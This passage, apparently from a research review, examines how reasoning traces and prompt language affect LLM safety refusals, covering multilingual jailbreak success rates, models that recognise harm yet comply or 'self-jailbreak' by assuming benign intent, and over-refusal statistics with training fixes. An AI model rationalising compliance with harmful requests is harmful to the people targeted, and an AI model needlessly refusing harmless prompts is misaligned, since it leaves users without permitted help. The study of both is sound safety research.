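Developers have also tested released models in many languages, usually comparing models with and without reasoning. DeepSeek translated its own safety questions into 50 languages, producing 9,330 questions. A model judged each answer, giving 5 points for a safe answer, 4 for a refusal and 0 for an unsafe answer. Without the filter that screens conversations in DeepSeek's own service, the reasoning model R1 scored 74.2% of the possible points. V3, built on the same base model but without long reasoning, scored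 75.3%. With the filter, R1 scored 85.9% and V3 scored 86.5%.

Reasoning therefore gave R1 no overall advantage. DeepSeek did not report the language of R1's traces, so the test can't separate the effect of reasoning in English from that of reasoning in Chinese or in the user's language. The scores also combine refusals and unsafe answers into one number, so a score of 74.2% could mean anything from 7% unsafe answers, if all the rest are refusals, to 26%, if there are no refusals.

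In DeepSeek's results on the original Chinese and English questions, R1 gave unsafe answers 25.2% of the time and V3 17.6%. Under the same points system, these results convert to scores of about 73.7% for R1 and 80.8% for V3. V3's score was more than 5 points lower across the fifty languages than in these two, while R1's was about the same. We would expect this if reasoning in English or Chinese protected R1 in other languages, but V3's drop may have nothing to do with the absence of reasoning. GPT-4o doesn't write a trace either, and it scored about 74.6% in the two languages and 75.2% in the fifty.

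In its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic gives results for harmful and harmless prompts in English, Arabic, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian, with extended thinking on and off. The table shows how often the model gave a harmful response to harmful prompts and how often it refused harmless ones.

| Model | Harmful responses, thinking off | Harmful responses, thinking on | Over-refusal, thinking off | Over-refusal, thinking on |
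|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.47% | 0.26% | 0.80% | 0.56% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.43% | 0.18% | 0.74% | 0.93% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.63% | 1.47% | 0.10% | 0.07% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.55% | 1.05% | 0.33% | 0.20% |

Thinking reduced harmful responses in all four models. It also clearly reduced over-refusal in Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, while the changes in the other two were within the margins of error. This is good evidence that reasoning can make refusals more accurate, since more caution alone wouldn't reduce over-refusal.

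The benefit was less consistent on a harder set of prompts, all in English. With thinking on, Haiku 4.5 refused 4.87% of harmless prompts instead of 7.15%, but its rate of harmful responses rose from 0.95% to 1.81%. Reasoning in English can therefore make a model more willing to answer even when the prompt is already in English.

Opus 4.6 was more cautious in Arabic and Hindi than in English, but no more accurate overall. It gave harmful responses to 0.89% of harmful prompts in English, its worst result, compared with 0.13% in Arabic and 0.22% in Hindi. But it refused 0.37% of harmless prompts in English, compared with 1.09% in Arabic and 1.06% in Hindi. When both kinds of prompt count equally, its accuracy is 99.4% in all three languages. These results combine runs with thinking on and off.

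These differences are tiny, and Anthropic describes the standard tests as nearly saturated. Newer models don't always score better. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests but gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.

xAI's *Grok 4.20 model card* (2026) describes a refusal test with several thousand harmful prompts in six languages. A single refusal rate for such a mixture can't show whether a model does worse in Arabic than in English. Anthropic's tables do separate the languages, but not by thinking on and off within each one, and they don't give the language of the thinking. They can't show whether thinking helps more in Arabic than in English, or whether an Arabic trace would help as much as an English one.

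## Why can a model recognise harm in English and still comply?

Suppose the man who wants to read his wife's messages uses a model that reasons in English. In its trace, the model concludes that he wants to spy on her, but its answer explains in Bengali how to install the app. The Bengali prompt may have led to a weaker trace than an English prompt would have. Or the trace may have been good enough, but the model didn't act on it when answering. Better reasoning in English would help only in the first case.

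In September 2026, Zhang and colleagues tried to separate these explanations using two open models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma4-12B. They tested the models in several languages on MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful prompts, and used GPT-4o to judge whether each answer complied with the prompt.

### Swapping the trace

The researchers first let each model write its own trace and answer. They then replaced that trace with the one the model had written for the English version of the same prompt, and let it answer again. These are the attack success rates:

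| Prompt language | Qwen3-8B, own trace | Qwen3-8B, trace from English prompt | Gemma4-12B, own trace | Gemma4-12B, trace from English prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 11.75% | – | 4.76% | – |
| Chinese | 9.21% | 10.48% | 6.67% | 6.03% |
| Thai | 13.33% | 11.43% | 6.98% | 6.98% |
| Korean | 14.92% | 15.24% | 8.25% | 8.57% |
| Afrikaans | 15.56% | 14.92% | 9.84% | 8.89% |
| Bengali | 15.87% | 16.19% | 11.11% | 10.79% |
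| Nepali | 27.62% | 27.94% | 7.62% | 6.67% |
| Average without English | 16.09% | 16.03% | 8.41% | 7.99% |

The swap lowered the average by 0.06 points for Qwen and 0.42 points for Gemma. The largest change in any language was 6 answers out of 315, for Thai on Qwen.

The Nepali result is the most striking. Qwen gave 37 harmful answers to the English prompts and 88 to the Nepali prompts. The traces were the same in both cases, so a difference in the traces can't explain the gap.

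Qwen had little or no gap in Chinese and Thai. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) also found that the gap is far from universal. Of 61 configurations of closed models tested on MultiJail, 22 were more vulnerable in English than in low-resource languages.

The swap tests the content of the trace more than its language, because most of the original traces were probably already in English. The result suggests that reading the prompt in Nepali doesn't make the trace much less useful. It doesn't show whether a trace written in Nepali would be safer, which is closer to what the LMSYS-Toxic comparison tested. The averages could also hide opposing changes if the new traces prevented some harmful answers but caused about as many others.

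### Safe traces followed by unsafe answers

Zhang and colleagues also measured trace–answer inconsistency, the share of all prompts for which a judge rated the trace safe but the answer unsafe. Dividing this by the attack success rate gives the approximate share of unsafe answers that followed a safe trace. (The shares are rough because the two rates may come from different judges.)

| Prompt language | Qwen3-8B, inconsistency | Qwen3-8B, share of unsafe answers | Gemma4-12B, inconsistency | Gemma4-12B, share of unsafe answers |
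|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.24% | 2% | 1.90% | 40% |
| Chinese | 2.54% | 28% | 3.17% | 48% |
| Thai | 2.86% | 21% | 4.44% | 64% |
| Korean | 3.81% | 26% | 5.40% | 65% |
| Afrikaans | 4.76% | 31% | 6.03% | 61% |
| Bengali | 5.71% | 36% | 6.67% | 60% |
| Nepali | 6.67% | 24% | 3.81% | 50% |

On Nepali prompts, Qwen had an inconsistency rate of 6.67% and an attack success rate of 27.62%, so about a quarter of its unsafe answers followed a safe trace. Most of the rest presumably followed an unsafe one. Gemma gave far fewer unsafe answers, but at least half of them followed a safe trace in every language except English and Chinese.

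Zhang and colleagues report even higher inconsistency for Qwen on a second test, AdvBench-X, with 13.97% in Nepali and 8.89% in Bengali. But the Qwen column for that test may contain a mistake, because all its nonzero figures correspond to whole numbers of answers out of 315, the size of MultiJail, rather than 520, the size of AdvBench.

A trace can also count as safe without showing that the model recognised the harm. Under the instructions for the judge that Zhang and colleagues used in training, text is safe if it refuses or contains nothing unsafe. If the same definition applies here, a trace that only restates the question and plans the format of the answer is safe. A trace in which the model recognises the harm, but then justifies complying and plans a harmful answer, would be unsafe. The inconsistency rate can therefore overstate or understate how often a model recognises harm and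 still complies.

The inconsistency rates seem at first to conflict with the result of the swap. About 66 of Qwen's 87 harmful answers in Nepali followed traces that the judge didn't rate safe. English prompts led to far fewer harmful answers, so if those traces had caused the harmful answers, replacing them with traces from English prompts should have prevented many of them, but the total rose by one.

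A likely explanation is that the model's reaction to the Nepali prompt pushes both the trace and the answer towards compliance, so the two agree without one causing the other. The swap supports this, because at least 51 of the 88 harmful Nepali answers followed a trace that had ended in a safe answer in English, more than twice the 21 cases counted by the inconsistency rate. That rate may therefore understate how weakly Nepali answers depend on the trace. The inconsistency rate after the swap would help test this, but Zhang and colleagues report it only for the original traces.

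### How much does the answer draw on the trace?

When a model writes each word of its answer, a mechanism called attention combines information from the prompt, the trace and the answer so far. Zhang and colleagues split the result into the part that comes from the trace and the part that comes from everything else. For one answer token in one layer of the model, they calculate

r = ‖o(trace)‖² ÷ (‖o(all)‖² + ε)

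Here o(all) is the attention output from all the earlier text, o(trace) is the part of it from the trace, and ‖ ‖² is the squared length of a vector. The tiny number ε prevents division by zero. Averaging r over all answer tokens and the later half of the layers gives R, the average contribution of the trace. The think gap score is the difference between languages:

think gap score = R(English) − R(other language)

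If the contribution were 0.30 in English and 0.26 in Nepali, the score would be 0.04. A positive score means the trace contributes less to the answer in the other language than in English.

Languages with higher scores generally had higher attack success rates. Nepali had the highest of both on Qwen, and Bengali on Gemma. But with only six languages per model, this is weak evidence that low use of the trace causes harmful answers. The score also measures how much the trace contributes, not whether that contribution concerns safety. Zhang and colleagues give a proof linking a positive score to less safe answers. But the proof assumes that the trace mainly carries safety information and that the model uses less of it in other languages, which is largely what they need to show.

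Answer length could also affect the score. Nepali and Bengali probably need more tokens than English for the same sentence, as Greek does. As an answer gets longer, the model has more of it to draw on when generating the next token, so the trace's contribution could fall for reasons unrelated to safety.

Masking parts of the model gives stronger evidence. Zhang and colleagues ran 700 harmful queries in several languages with thinking on and off. They disabled individual "neurons", their term for rows or columns of the attention matrices, and measured how much the model's internal state changed while it wrote the answer. They selected the neurons that ranked in the top 3% by this measure with thinking on but not with thinking off, and called them safety think neurons.

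Disabling these neurons raised the average attack success rate on MultiJail from 15.5% to 31.1% for Qwen and from 7.9% to 51.8% for Gemma. Disabling the same number of random neurons in the same layers raised it only to 15.9% and 9.4%, so the chosen neurons do help the models refuse.

It is less clear that these neurons do so by carrying a safety judgement from the trace to the answer. The researchers chose them for their large effect on the output, so random neurons are a weak comparison. The neurons that matter most with thinking off would have been a better one. General damage to the model doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, though, since Gemma's accuracy on school arithmetic stayed close to normal.

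### Training answers to match traces

ACTR, the training method that Zhang and colleagues propose, rewards the model for making its answer agree with its trace. For each harmful prompt, the model makes eight attempts. GPT-4o-mini labels each trace and answer as safe, unsafe or invalid. The reward is

r = 1 if both are safe or both are unsafe, and 0 otherwise

The training then makes attempts with above-average rewards more likely, as in GRPO, but changes only the parameters of the safety think neurons. It uses the 700 queries in six languages other than English.

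Zhang and colleagues compared this with applying the same training to random neurons. The table gives average attack success rates on MultiJail and the refusal rates on XSTest, from which the last column is calculated.

| Model | Harmful answers, MultiJail | Unsafe prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | Refusal accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, original | 15.5% | 77.0% | 4.4% | 87.3% |
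| Qwen3-8B, random neurons | 1.9% | 86.0% | 52.0% | 64.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, ACTR | 1.6% | 89.5% | 6.4% | 91.8% |
| Gemma4-12B, original | 7.9% | 82.0% | 4.8% | 89.3% |
| Gemma4-12B, random neurons | 1.9% | 83.0% | 46.8% | 66.4% |
| ​Gemma4-12B, ACTR | 1.7% | 89.0% | 4.8% | 92.4% |

Training random neurons lowers the attack success rate almost as much as ACTR does, but it makes both models refuse about half of the harmless prompts, whereas ACTR improves their refusal accuracy. These refusal results come from XSTest, which is in English. Zhang and colleagues report no over-refusal rates for Nepali or Bengali, where ACTR had the most to change.

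The gains also extended to languages outside the training data. Qwen's attack success rate fell from 62.9% to 1.3% in Swahili and from 12.7% to 0.6% in Javanese. Gemma improved less. In Javanese, for example, its rate fell from 10.8% to 8.6%.

Closer agreement between trace and answer can't explain most of this improvement. If training had only made Qwen's answers consistent with its safe traces, the rate of harmful answers in Nepali would have fallen by about 7 points, from 28% to 21%. The evidence is even clearer in English, where hardly any harmful answers came after a safe trace, but training still cut the rate from 11.75% to 0.63%. Training must also have made the traces safer, or made Qwen refuse more often regardless of what the trace contained.

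The reward doesn't require either of these, since a harmful trace with a harmful answer scores as high as a refusal in both. Refusing in both places may be the easiest way to be consistent when every training prompt is harmful. The researchers also tested the models during training and kept the best-performing version, which may have favoured runs that drifted towards refusal.

Zhang and colleagues say they avoided rewarding safe answers directly because that could cause over-refusal. But training random neurons with the same reward produced severe over-refusal, so the choice of neurons must have prevented it. It is still unclear why the chosen neurons allow more selective refusals.

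Training did little harm to accuracy. Qwen's average on MGSM rose from 85.0% to 89.2%, and its average on a multilingual knowledge test barely changed. Gemma's average on the same test rose from 42.3% to 49.0%, but its Thai score was only 4.9% before training and 8.4% after. Both Thai scores are far below chance, so Gemma's gain may partly reflect better formatting.

### Does the trace decide the outcome in English?

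English-language studies suggest that the reasoning trace does affect the answer, but mostly through its beginning. If answers barely depended on the trace even in English, the weak effect of swapping traces would have little to do with language.

Yamaguchi and colleagues gave four reasoning models 2,446 harmful and borderline prompts. Each model wrote five traces per prompt and then five answers per trace. A judge scored each answer from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full compliance. If the trace had no influence, answers that share a trace should vary about as much as answers to the same prompt in general. The table gives the average standard deviation of the scores:

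| Model | All answers to a prompt | Answers that share a trace |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Part of each drop is a statistical artifact, because five answers tend to vary less than 25 even when the trace makes no difference. This can't explain the result for GPT-OSS-20B, whose outcome was almost fixed once it had written its trace. Zhang and colleagues also tested Qwen3-8B, for which the drop is smaller and the effect less certain.

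In one example, the prompt asked for instructions on identity theft. When the trace of R1-Distill-Llama-8B opened with "I'm trying to figure out" how someone might do it, the average score over 15 attempts was 0.98. When it opened with "someone is asking me" how to do it, the score was 0.00. The first opening treats the crime as a problem for the model to solve, while the second treats it as a request from someone else. GPT-OSS-20B tended to settle more gradually over the trace.

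Ri and colleagues, who could often predict refusals from the first token of the trace, also cut traces short and had the models answer from that point. They measured how much the outcome still varied with

V = 4q(1 − q)

where q is the share of answers that were refusals. V is 1 when refusal and compliance are equally likely, and 0 when the outcome is certain. After only the first 20% of the trace, the average was already below 0.2, about what we would expect if one answer in 19 differed from the rest.

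The later reasoning often looks like deliberation but has little effect on the answer. In 15% to 34% of traces, the model switched at least once between sentences that leaned towards refusal and sentences that leaned towards compliance. Between 71% and 92% of these switches had no statistically significant effect on the answer. Those that did nearly always moved the answer in the direction of the new sentences.

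None of the four models gave both fewer harmful answers and fewer needless refusals with thinking turned on. Qwen3-8B and two others became more compliant in general, while GPT-OSS-20B refused more often.

These results are consistent if the prompt determines whether the model complies in most cases, and the opening of the trace determines it in many of the rest. They may also explain why Zhang and colleagues' swap had so little effect. The model still had the Nepali prompt in context when it wrote the answer, and its initial reaction to that prompt may have outweighed the swapped-in trace.

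Another possibility is that the model becomes less likely to refuse at the end of the trace. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, trained a classifier to estimate from a model's internal state how likely it was to refuse, and applied it at every point in the trace. In reasoning models with poor safety training, the estimate rose, stayed high for most of the trace, and dropped sharply at the last few tokens before the answer. Disabling 3% of the attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens, reduced the attack success rate to below 10%.

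The classifier may partly detect harmful topics rather than an intention to refuse, because its refusal examples came from harmful prompts and its other examples came from ordinary conversations. The effect of disabling the heads is better evidence that some components suppress refusals at this point.

The end of the trace is also where an English-pivot model switches to the user's language, so a similar drop could explain why safe English traces can precede unsafe Nepali answers. Yin and colleagues used English prompts and found little or no drop in the thinking version of Qwen3, which fits Qwen3-8B's very low inconsistency in English. Repeating the measurement with Nepali prompts would show whether the drop appears when the model has to change language.

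A model can also reason its way out of refusing in its trace. Yong and Bach (2026), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, found that models trained to reason about mathematics or code sometimes do this, for example by assuming that the user has a good reason for asking. In more than 85% of such cases, the model had already recognised the harm in its trace. This happens entirely in English, so a model can recognise harm and still comply without a change of language.

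### Harm detection inside the model

A model's internal state can contain information that doesn't appear in its answer. Aziz and colleagues looked for signs that three models without reasoning traces (Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B) detected harm in 23 languages. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful prompts in high-resource languages, 78.9% in medium-resource ones and 43.9% in low-resource ones.

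To find out whether the models had failed to notice the harm, the researchers averaged each model's internal state over harmful prompts in ten high-resource languages, did the same for harmless prompts, and took the difference. This gives a direction v in the model's internal space, scaled to length 1. The harmfulness score of a new prompt x with internal state h(x) is

s(x) = h(x) · v

In most languages, a random harmful prompt scored higher than a random harmless one more than 85% of the time, and even the weakest results in low-resource languages were far better than chance. Yet in Amharic, Qwen2.5-7B refused 4.4% of harmful prompts and 5.4% of harmless ones, so its refusals did not distinguish between the two.

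Harmful prompts scored lower in low-resource languages, which may explain why the models refused less. Suppose a model refuses prompts that score above 10. If harmful English prompts score about 14 and harmless ones about 4, it refuses only the harmful ones. If harmful Yoruba prompts score about 8 and harmless ones about 1, it refuses neither, even though the two groups are just as easy to separate.

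Aziz and colleagues tested this by adding the direction v to the model's internal state, which restored many refusals. They then built a classifier that added v for prompts it labelled harmful and removed v for the others. With 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in each low-resource language, the models refused 67.2% of harmful prompts and 12.7% of harmless ones.

In Gemma, 94% of the remaining failures were harmful prompts that the classifier had misclassified as harmless. In Qwen, 68% were prompts that the classifier had correctly flagged but the model complied with even after the researchers added v, so better detection alone would not prevent those failures.

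In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, Kompella and Mahajan (2026) studied Sarvam-30B, an open model that writes reasoning traces and is built for English and the major Indian languages. When the prompt was in an Indian language, 90% to 95% of the characters in the trace were in the English script.

They calculated a separate harm direction for English and each of five Indian languages. In the middle of the network, the English direction had a cosine similarity of about 0.90 with the Indian ones, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The difference between harmful and harmless prompts had a length of 37.4 in English, compared with 22 to 25 in the Indian languages. The smaller difference in the Indian languages resembles the lower scores that Aziz and colleagues found.

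When Sarvam-30B refused, the accompanying change in its internal state was almost unrelated to the harm direction, with a similarity of at most 0.10, and was largest in the last layers. Adding the harm direction once had no lasting effect, but adding it at every token turned 65% of the harmful answers into refusals and made the model refuse only 4% of harmless prompts. Detecting harm seems to lead to a refusal in this model only if the signal persists while it writes.

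The later stages also differ more between languages. Sarvam-30B sends each token through a few of its 128 sub-networks, called experts. In the middle of the network, five to seven of the ten experts most closely associated with harm in English were also among the top ten in each Indian language. In the last layer, the overlap was two at most. A model could therefore detect harm the same way in Hindi and English but refuse much less reliably in Hindi. Kompella and Mahajan call this a candidate explanation, and they tested refusals during reasoning in only this model.

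Results for African languages contradict the idea of a shared harm signal. Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, translated harmful questions into Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, had native speakers correct them, and wrote further versions adapted to local culture. They then measured how much of the English signal was left:

retained signal = (d(English) · d(language)) ÷ (d(English) · d(English)) × 100%

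Here d is the difference between a model's average internal states for harmful and harmless prompts. In most combinations of model and language, less than 10% of the English signal remained, and in several the figure was negative. The main exception was Swahili in Llama, at about 27%. Cultural adaptation barely changed these figures.

Low percentages don't by themselves contradict Aziz and colleagues, because a small retained signal can still separate harmful from harmless prompts if the scores within each group vary little. Negative percentages are harder to reconcile, because they mean harmful prompts score lower than harmless ones on average. Both studies cover Amharic and Swahili and use Llama and Qwen2.5 models of similar size. But Oppong and colleagues relied on English alone, used different prompts, and took their main measurements at layer 16 in every model. Aziz and colleagues combined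 ten languages and chose the layer where removing the direction reduced refusals most. Tokenizers also split Amharic into many small tokens, which may distort the measurements.

Aziz and colleagues have the stronger evidence, because they changed the models' internal states and observed the effect on refusals, while Oppong and colleagues report only correlations. But the answer may well differ between languages and models. When a model detects little harm in a Twi or Hausa prompt, an English trace could help by restating the request in a language the model's safety training covers. When the model already detects the harm but doesn't refuse, as seems to happen in many other low-resource languages, an English trace that repeats the warning would probably help much less.

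## In which language should safety reasoning be trained?

A developer who wants a model to refuse well in Bengali has to choose a language for both the training prompts and the reasoning traces. Training on Bengali prompts with English traces teaches the model to reason about Bengali requests in English, while using Bengali traces teaches it to reason in Bengali too. The few comparisons so far suggest that the language of the traces makes little difference, and that having prompts in the user's language matters more.

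### Teaching a model to reason about a policy

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how the company trained its o-series reasoning models to reason about safety. Earlier methods used a written safety policy only to label or rank answers, so the model had to learn the rules from examples. Deliberative alignment trains the model on the rules themselves and on reasoning about them.

OpenAI first trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data. It then gives the model prompts with the relevant parts of the safety policy, and the model writes traces that refer to the policy. A second model, which also has the policy, filters the results. OpenAI then deletes the policy from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on the prompts, traces and answers that passed the filter, so that the model learns to recall the rules without being shown them. Finally, it trains the model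 with reinforcement learning, using scores from a model that has the policy. OpenAI reports that o1, trained this way, resisted harmful requests better than GPT-4o and refused fewer harmless ones.

In OpenAI's sample trace, o1 does something close to English-pivot reasoning. The user writes in ROT13, a code that shifts each letter 13 places in the alphabet, and asks how to take payments for a porn site without the police finding out. o1 decodes the message, restates it in English, compares it with the policy on helping people break the law, and refuses. A Bengali message would need the same steps with translation in place of decoding, but translation can lose some of the meaning, which decoding ROT13 does not.

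OpenAI also reports that the training generalises well to unfamiliar safety situations. The announcement gives no results by language, so it doesn't show whether English safety traces are enough for Bengali prompts.

### Translating the prompts, then the traces

Zahraa Al Sahili tested this directly in *Multilingual Safety Alignment Is Not “Just Translate the Prompt”* (2026), a five-week project for a course by BlueDot, an AI safety training organisation. The training data came from STAR-1, a set of about 1,000 English examples whose traces justify each answer by a safety policy. GPT-4o mini translated the examples. The model was a 1.5-billion-parameter version of R1-Distill that its developers had further trained to reason in the user's language.

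Al Sahili compared the original model with three fine-tuned versions. The table gives the average share of safe answers in English, Thai, Spanish, French and Hindi on two sets of harmful prompts, StrongREJECT and JailbreakBench.

| Training data | StrongREJECT | JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.374 | 0.570 |
| English prompts, English traces | 0.660 | 0.754 |
| Translated prompts, English traces | 0.805 | 0.832 |
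| Translated prompts, translated traces | 0.826 | 0.842 |

Training on English data alone gave the largest improvement. Translating the prompts added 0.145 on StrongREJECT and 0.078 on JailbreakBench, and translating the traces as well added only 0.021 and 0.010. Translating the prompts therefore accounts for almost nine-tenths of the advantage of multilingual over English-only training.

The write-up's title and main advice emphasize the translated traces, but their effect may be due to chance. JailbreakBench has 100 harmful prompts, so if Al Sahili used all of them in each language, a gain of 0.010 is 5 answers out of 500. The write-up reports one figure per condition, without margins of error. In the Greek experiments, changing only the random seed moved accuracy by several points.

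The gain from translated prompts is much larger, but it may come from extra training data. Translating 1,000 examples into several languages produces several thousand, and the write-up doesn't say whether Al Sahili kept the amount of training data equal. More data might also explain why the model with translated traces was often safer than the English-only model even on English prompts, the result Al Sahili found most surprising. Al Sahili suggests that the translations taught a more general safety procedure, but calls this an interpretation, not a proof.

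Extra data can't explain the difference between English and translated traces if both versions used the same translated prompts. But the choice of model may have favoured translated traces, because this model already reasoned in Thai about Thai prompts. Most reasoning models usually reason in English, even about prompts in other languages, so training them on translated traces would mean changing the language they reason in. Even with this model, English traces did almost as well.

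Al Sahili doesn't report which language the models reasoned in after training. Training on 1,000 English traces can be enough to make English the default, as it was for the s1 models, so the version with English traces may have switched to English reasoning. The name of the last condition, "translated questions and answers", suggests that the refusals after the traces also changed language. If so, some of the small gain could come from the language of the answers.

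A Llama 3 model judged all the answers, and its errors may differ between English and Hindi. The Hindi results also didn't always follow the overall pattern, particularly on JailbreakBench.

The most important omission is a test with harmless prompts, since a model that refused everything would score 1.000 on both tests. Multilingual safety training can make models refuse harmless prompts. Neuwinger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo-3-7B on a mixture of refusals and harmless answers in many languages. Its attack success rate on their HarmBench prompts fell from 21.5% to 4.3%, but its over-refusal rate rose from 2.7% to 28.4%. After further training on preferences between the model's own answers, attack success fell to 2.9% and over-refusal to 19.8%. Al Sahili's safest model could also be refusing harmless prompts.

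### Guard models that reason first

A guard model is a separate model that reads a message and classifies it as safe or unsafe. A reasoning guard writes an explanation before its verdict. Because the output is a classification, researchers usually score it with F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged messages that are really harmful) and recall (the share of harmful messages that the guard flags):

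F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A guard that flags everything has perfect recall but poor precision, so F1 penalises false alarms as long as the test contains harmless messages.

In *MrGuard*, Yang, Dan and colleagues (2025) built a guard that reasons in the language of the message. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on about 30,000 English examples and 6,000 in Arabic, Spanish, Chinese and Russian, with explanations written by GPT-4o-mini. Each non-English example included two explanations, one in English and one in the language of the message.

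They then used reinforcement learning in three stages. The first used English messages and close translations. The later ones added messages that GPT-4o-mini had rewritten with slang, local places and local food. To assign messages to stages, the researchers translated each one back into English and calculated its similarity to the English original. Messages with a similarity above 0.85 went into the first stage, those between 0.7 and 0.85 into the second, and the rest into the third. All three stages rewarded correct verdicts, and the last two also rewarded explanations in the language of the message.

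The researchers also trained versions without some of these parts. These are the F1 scores on three multilingual tests, averaged over languages:

| Version | RTP-LX | Aya | XSafety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full training | 89.27 | 98.18 | 93.48 |
| No language reward | 89.55 | 98.35 | 93.07 |
| No gradual increase in difficulty | 87.02 | 97.20 | 91.55 |
| No reinforcement learning | 84.05 | 95.05 | 88.78 |

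Without the language reward, the guard wrote most of its explanations in English. Its average accuracy over the three tests was 93.66, compared with 93.64 for the full version. The differences between the versions are too small to favour either language. Yang and colleagues describe the mostly English version as slightly better, but it was worse on XSafety. Reinforcement learning itself added 3 to 5 points.

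This is better evidence on trace language than Al Sahili's experiment, because the two guards were trained on the same examples and differed only in one reward. But the published ablations don't report results for each language, so English explanations could have helped in Hindi and hurt in Chinese. Both guards had also learned to explain in two languages during fine-tuning, so the comparison doesn't cover a guard trained only on English traces.

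The explanations themselves were worse outside English. In a sample of 100 messages, human volunteers found the explanations faithful 98% of the time in English, 87% in Chinese and 86% in Hindi. When the guard got a verdict on RTP-LX wrong, the usual fault was that it flagged a risk that wasn't in the message. Explanations for wrong verdicts also often relied on doubtful cultural assumptions, in 48% of cases in Japanese and 45% in Hindi, compared with 8% in English. (GPT-4.1-mini sorted these errors, and neither Japanese nor Hindi was in the training data.)

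The other guard is designed to reason in English. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking LLM Safeguards for Low-Resource Languages via Reasoning and Alignment*, trained Qwen2.5-3B on 1,000 English examples. DeepSeek V3 generated the reasoning traces, following a fixed plan: restate the conversation in English, copy out the relevant rules, and compare the two. After fine-tuning the model on these traces, the researchers used reinforcement learning to reward varied wording and a length near 512 tokens.

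In the last step, they translated the examples into five languages and looked for conversations that the guard judged correctly in one language and wrongly in another. Suppose it gets the English version of a conversation right and the Bengali version wrong. Training then makes the successful English output more likely in response to the Bengali version, and the failed output less likely. The loss is

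−log σ(β log[π(good) ÷ π₀(good)] − β log[π(bad) ÷ π₀(bad)]) + KL(π, π₀)

Here π₀ and π are the probabilities that the guard gives to an output before and after the change, σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and β sets the strength of the preference. The first part is ordinary preference training. The KL term measures how much the guard has changed on the English example it already got right, and keeps that change small.

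Chen and colleagues give results by language for SimpleSafetyTests, a set of 100 harmful prompts. With no harmless prompts there can be no false alarms, so precision is 100% and recall is F1 ÷ (2 − F1). In Bengali, for example, an F1 of 0.6928 means that the guard caught 53 of the 100 prompts. The same conversion gives the rest of this table:

| Language | No reasoning | Reasoning | Reasoning and cross-lingual training |
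|---|---|---|---|
| English | 94 | 94 | 96 |
| French | 95 | 92 | 94 |
| Chinese | 92 | 86 | 84 |
| Japanese | 87 | 86 | 86 |
| Hindi | 67 | 81 | 81 |
| Bengali | 53 | 81 | 82 |

Reasoning helped a great deal in Bengali and Hindi and not at all in the other languages. This would make sense if restating a message in English helps most in the languages where the model is weakest. But the reasoning guard also went through reinforcement learning, so the trace may not account for all of the improvement, and Chen and colleagues didn't train a guard to reason in Bengali for comparison.

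The cross-lingual training added little. On two tests that also contain harmless conversations, it raised Bengali and Hindi scores by about 1 point or less and lowered French scores slightly. Bengali remained 7 to 11 points behind English. The extra KL term did prevent some drops in score, since ordinary preference training on the same pairs lowered the Chinese scores by 5 and 8 points.

One published example raises doubt about how much the guard depends on its trace. The user asks how to set up a tent. The trace opens with a plan to understand the conversation in English, then describes a request for a new workout routine, but still correctly concludes that the conversation is harmless. The same text appears both as a training example and as an example of the finished guard, so one of the two may be a copying mistake. In either case, the verdict is correct even though the trace completely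 misreads the request.

### Borrowing English behaviour without translated traces

Researchers were training models on multilingual safety data before reasoning models became common. *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (2023), which introduced the MultiJail prompts, reports that such training reduced ChatGPT's unsafe answers by 6.24% when users meant no harm and by 20.92% when they attacked deliberately. It also made the model less useful. In *English as Defense Proxy*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) object to this trade-off and to the large datasets such training needs in every language. They propose drawing out the safety knowledge a model already has in English.

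Another way to avoid writing refusals for each language is to train on a safer model's refusals. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues trained three open models on refusals from OpenAI's o1-mini, but found that this made the models less safe.

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, train a student copy of the model to match a teacher copy's next-token probabilities, as in the mathematics training for African languages. Both copies receive a harmful prompt in, say, Bengali, but the teacher also receives an English version and an instruction to reason in English and answer in Bengali. The student learns to behave as if it had the English prompt and the instruction, and nobody has to write or translate a reasoning trace.

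Some tokens matter more than others for safety, such as the "can't" in "I can't help". The method gives each token a weight of

w = (1 − u) × (1 − p)

where u is the teacher's uncertainty about the next token, on a scale from 0 to 1, and p is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's first choice. If the teacher is nearly certain (u = 0.1) and the student gives its choice only 20%, the weight is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If the student already gives it 95%, the weight is 0.045. The training thus concentrates on places where a confident teacher and the student disagree. The weights made a modest difference, lowering Qwen3-8B's average attack success rate on MultiJail from 11.09% to 10.04%.

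The researchers trained on XSafety prompts in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali, and compared this with fine-tuning on safe answers that GPT-4o wrote in the same languages. The table shows attack success rates on MultiJail for the version of self-distillation in which the student writes the text and the teacher scores it. Korean, Javanese and Swahili were not in the training data.

| Prompt language | Qwen3-8B, original | Qwen3-8B, GPT-4o answers | Qwen3-8B, self-distillation | Llama-3-8B, original | Llama-3-8B, GPT-4o answers | Llama-3-8B, self-distillation |
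|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
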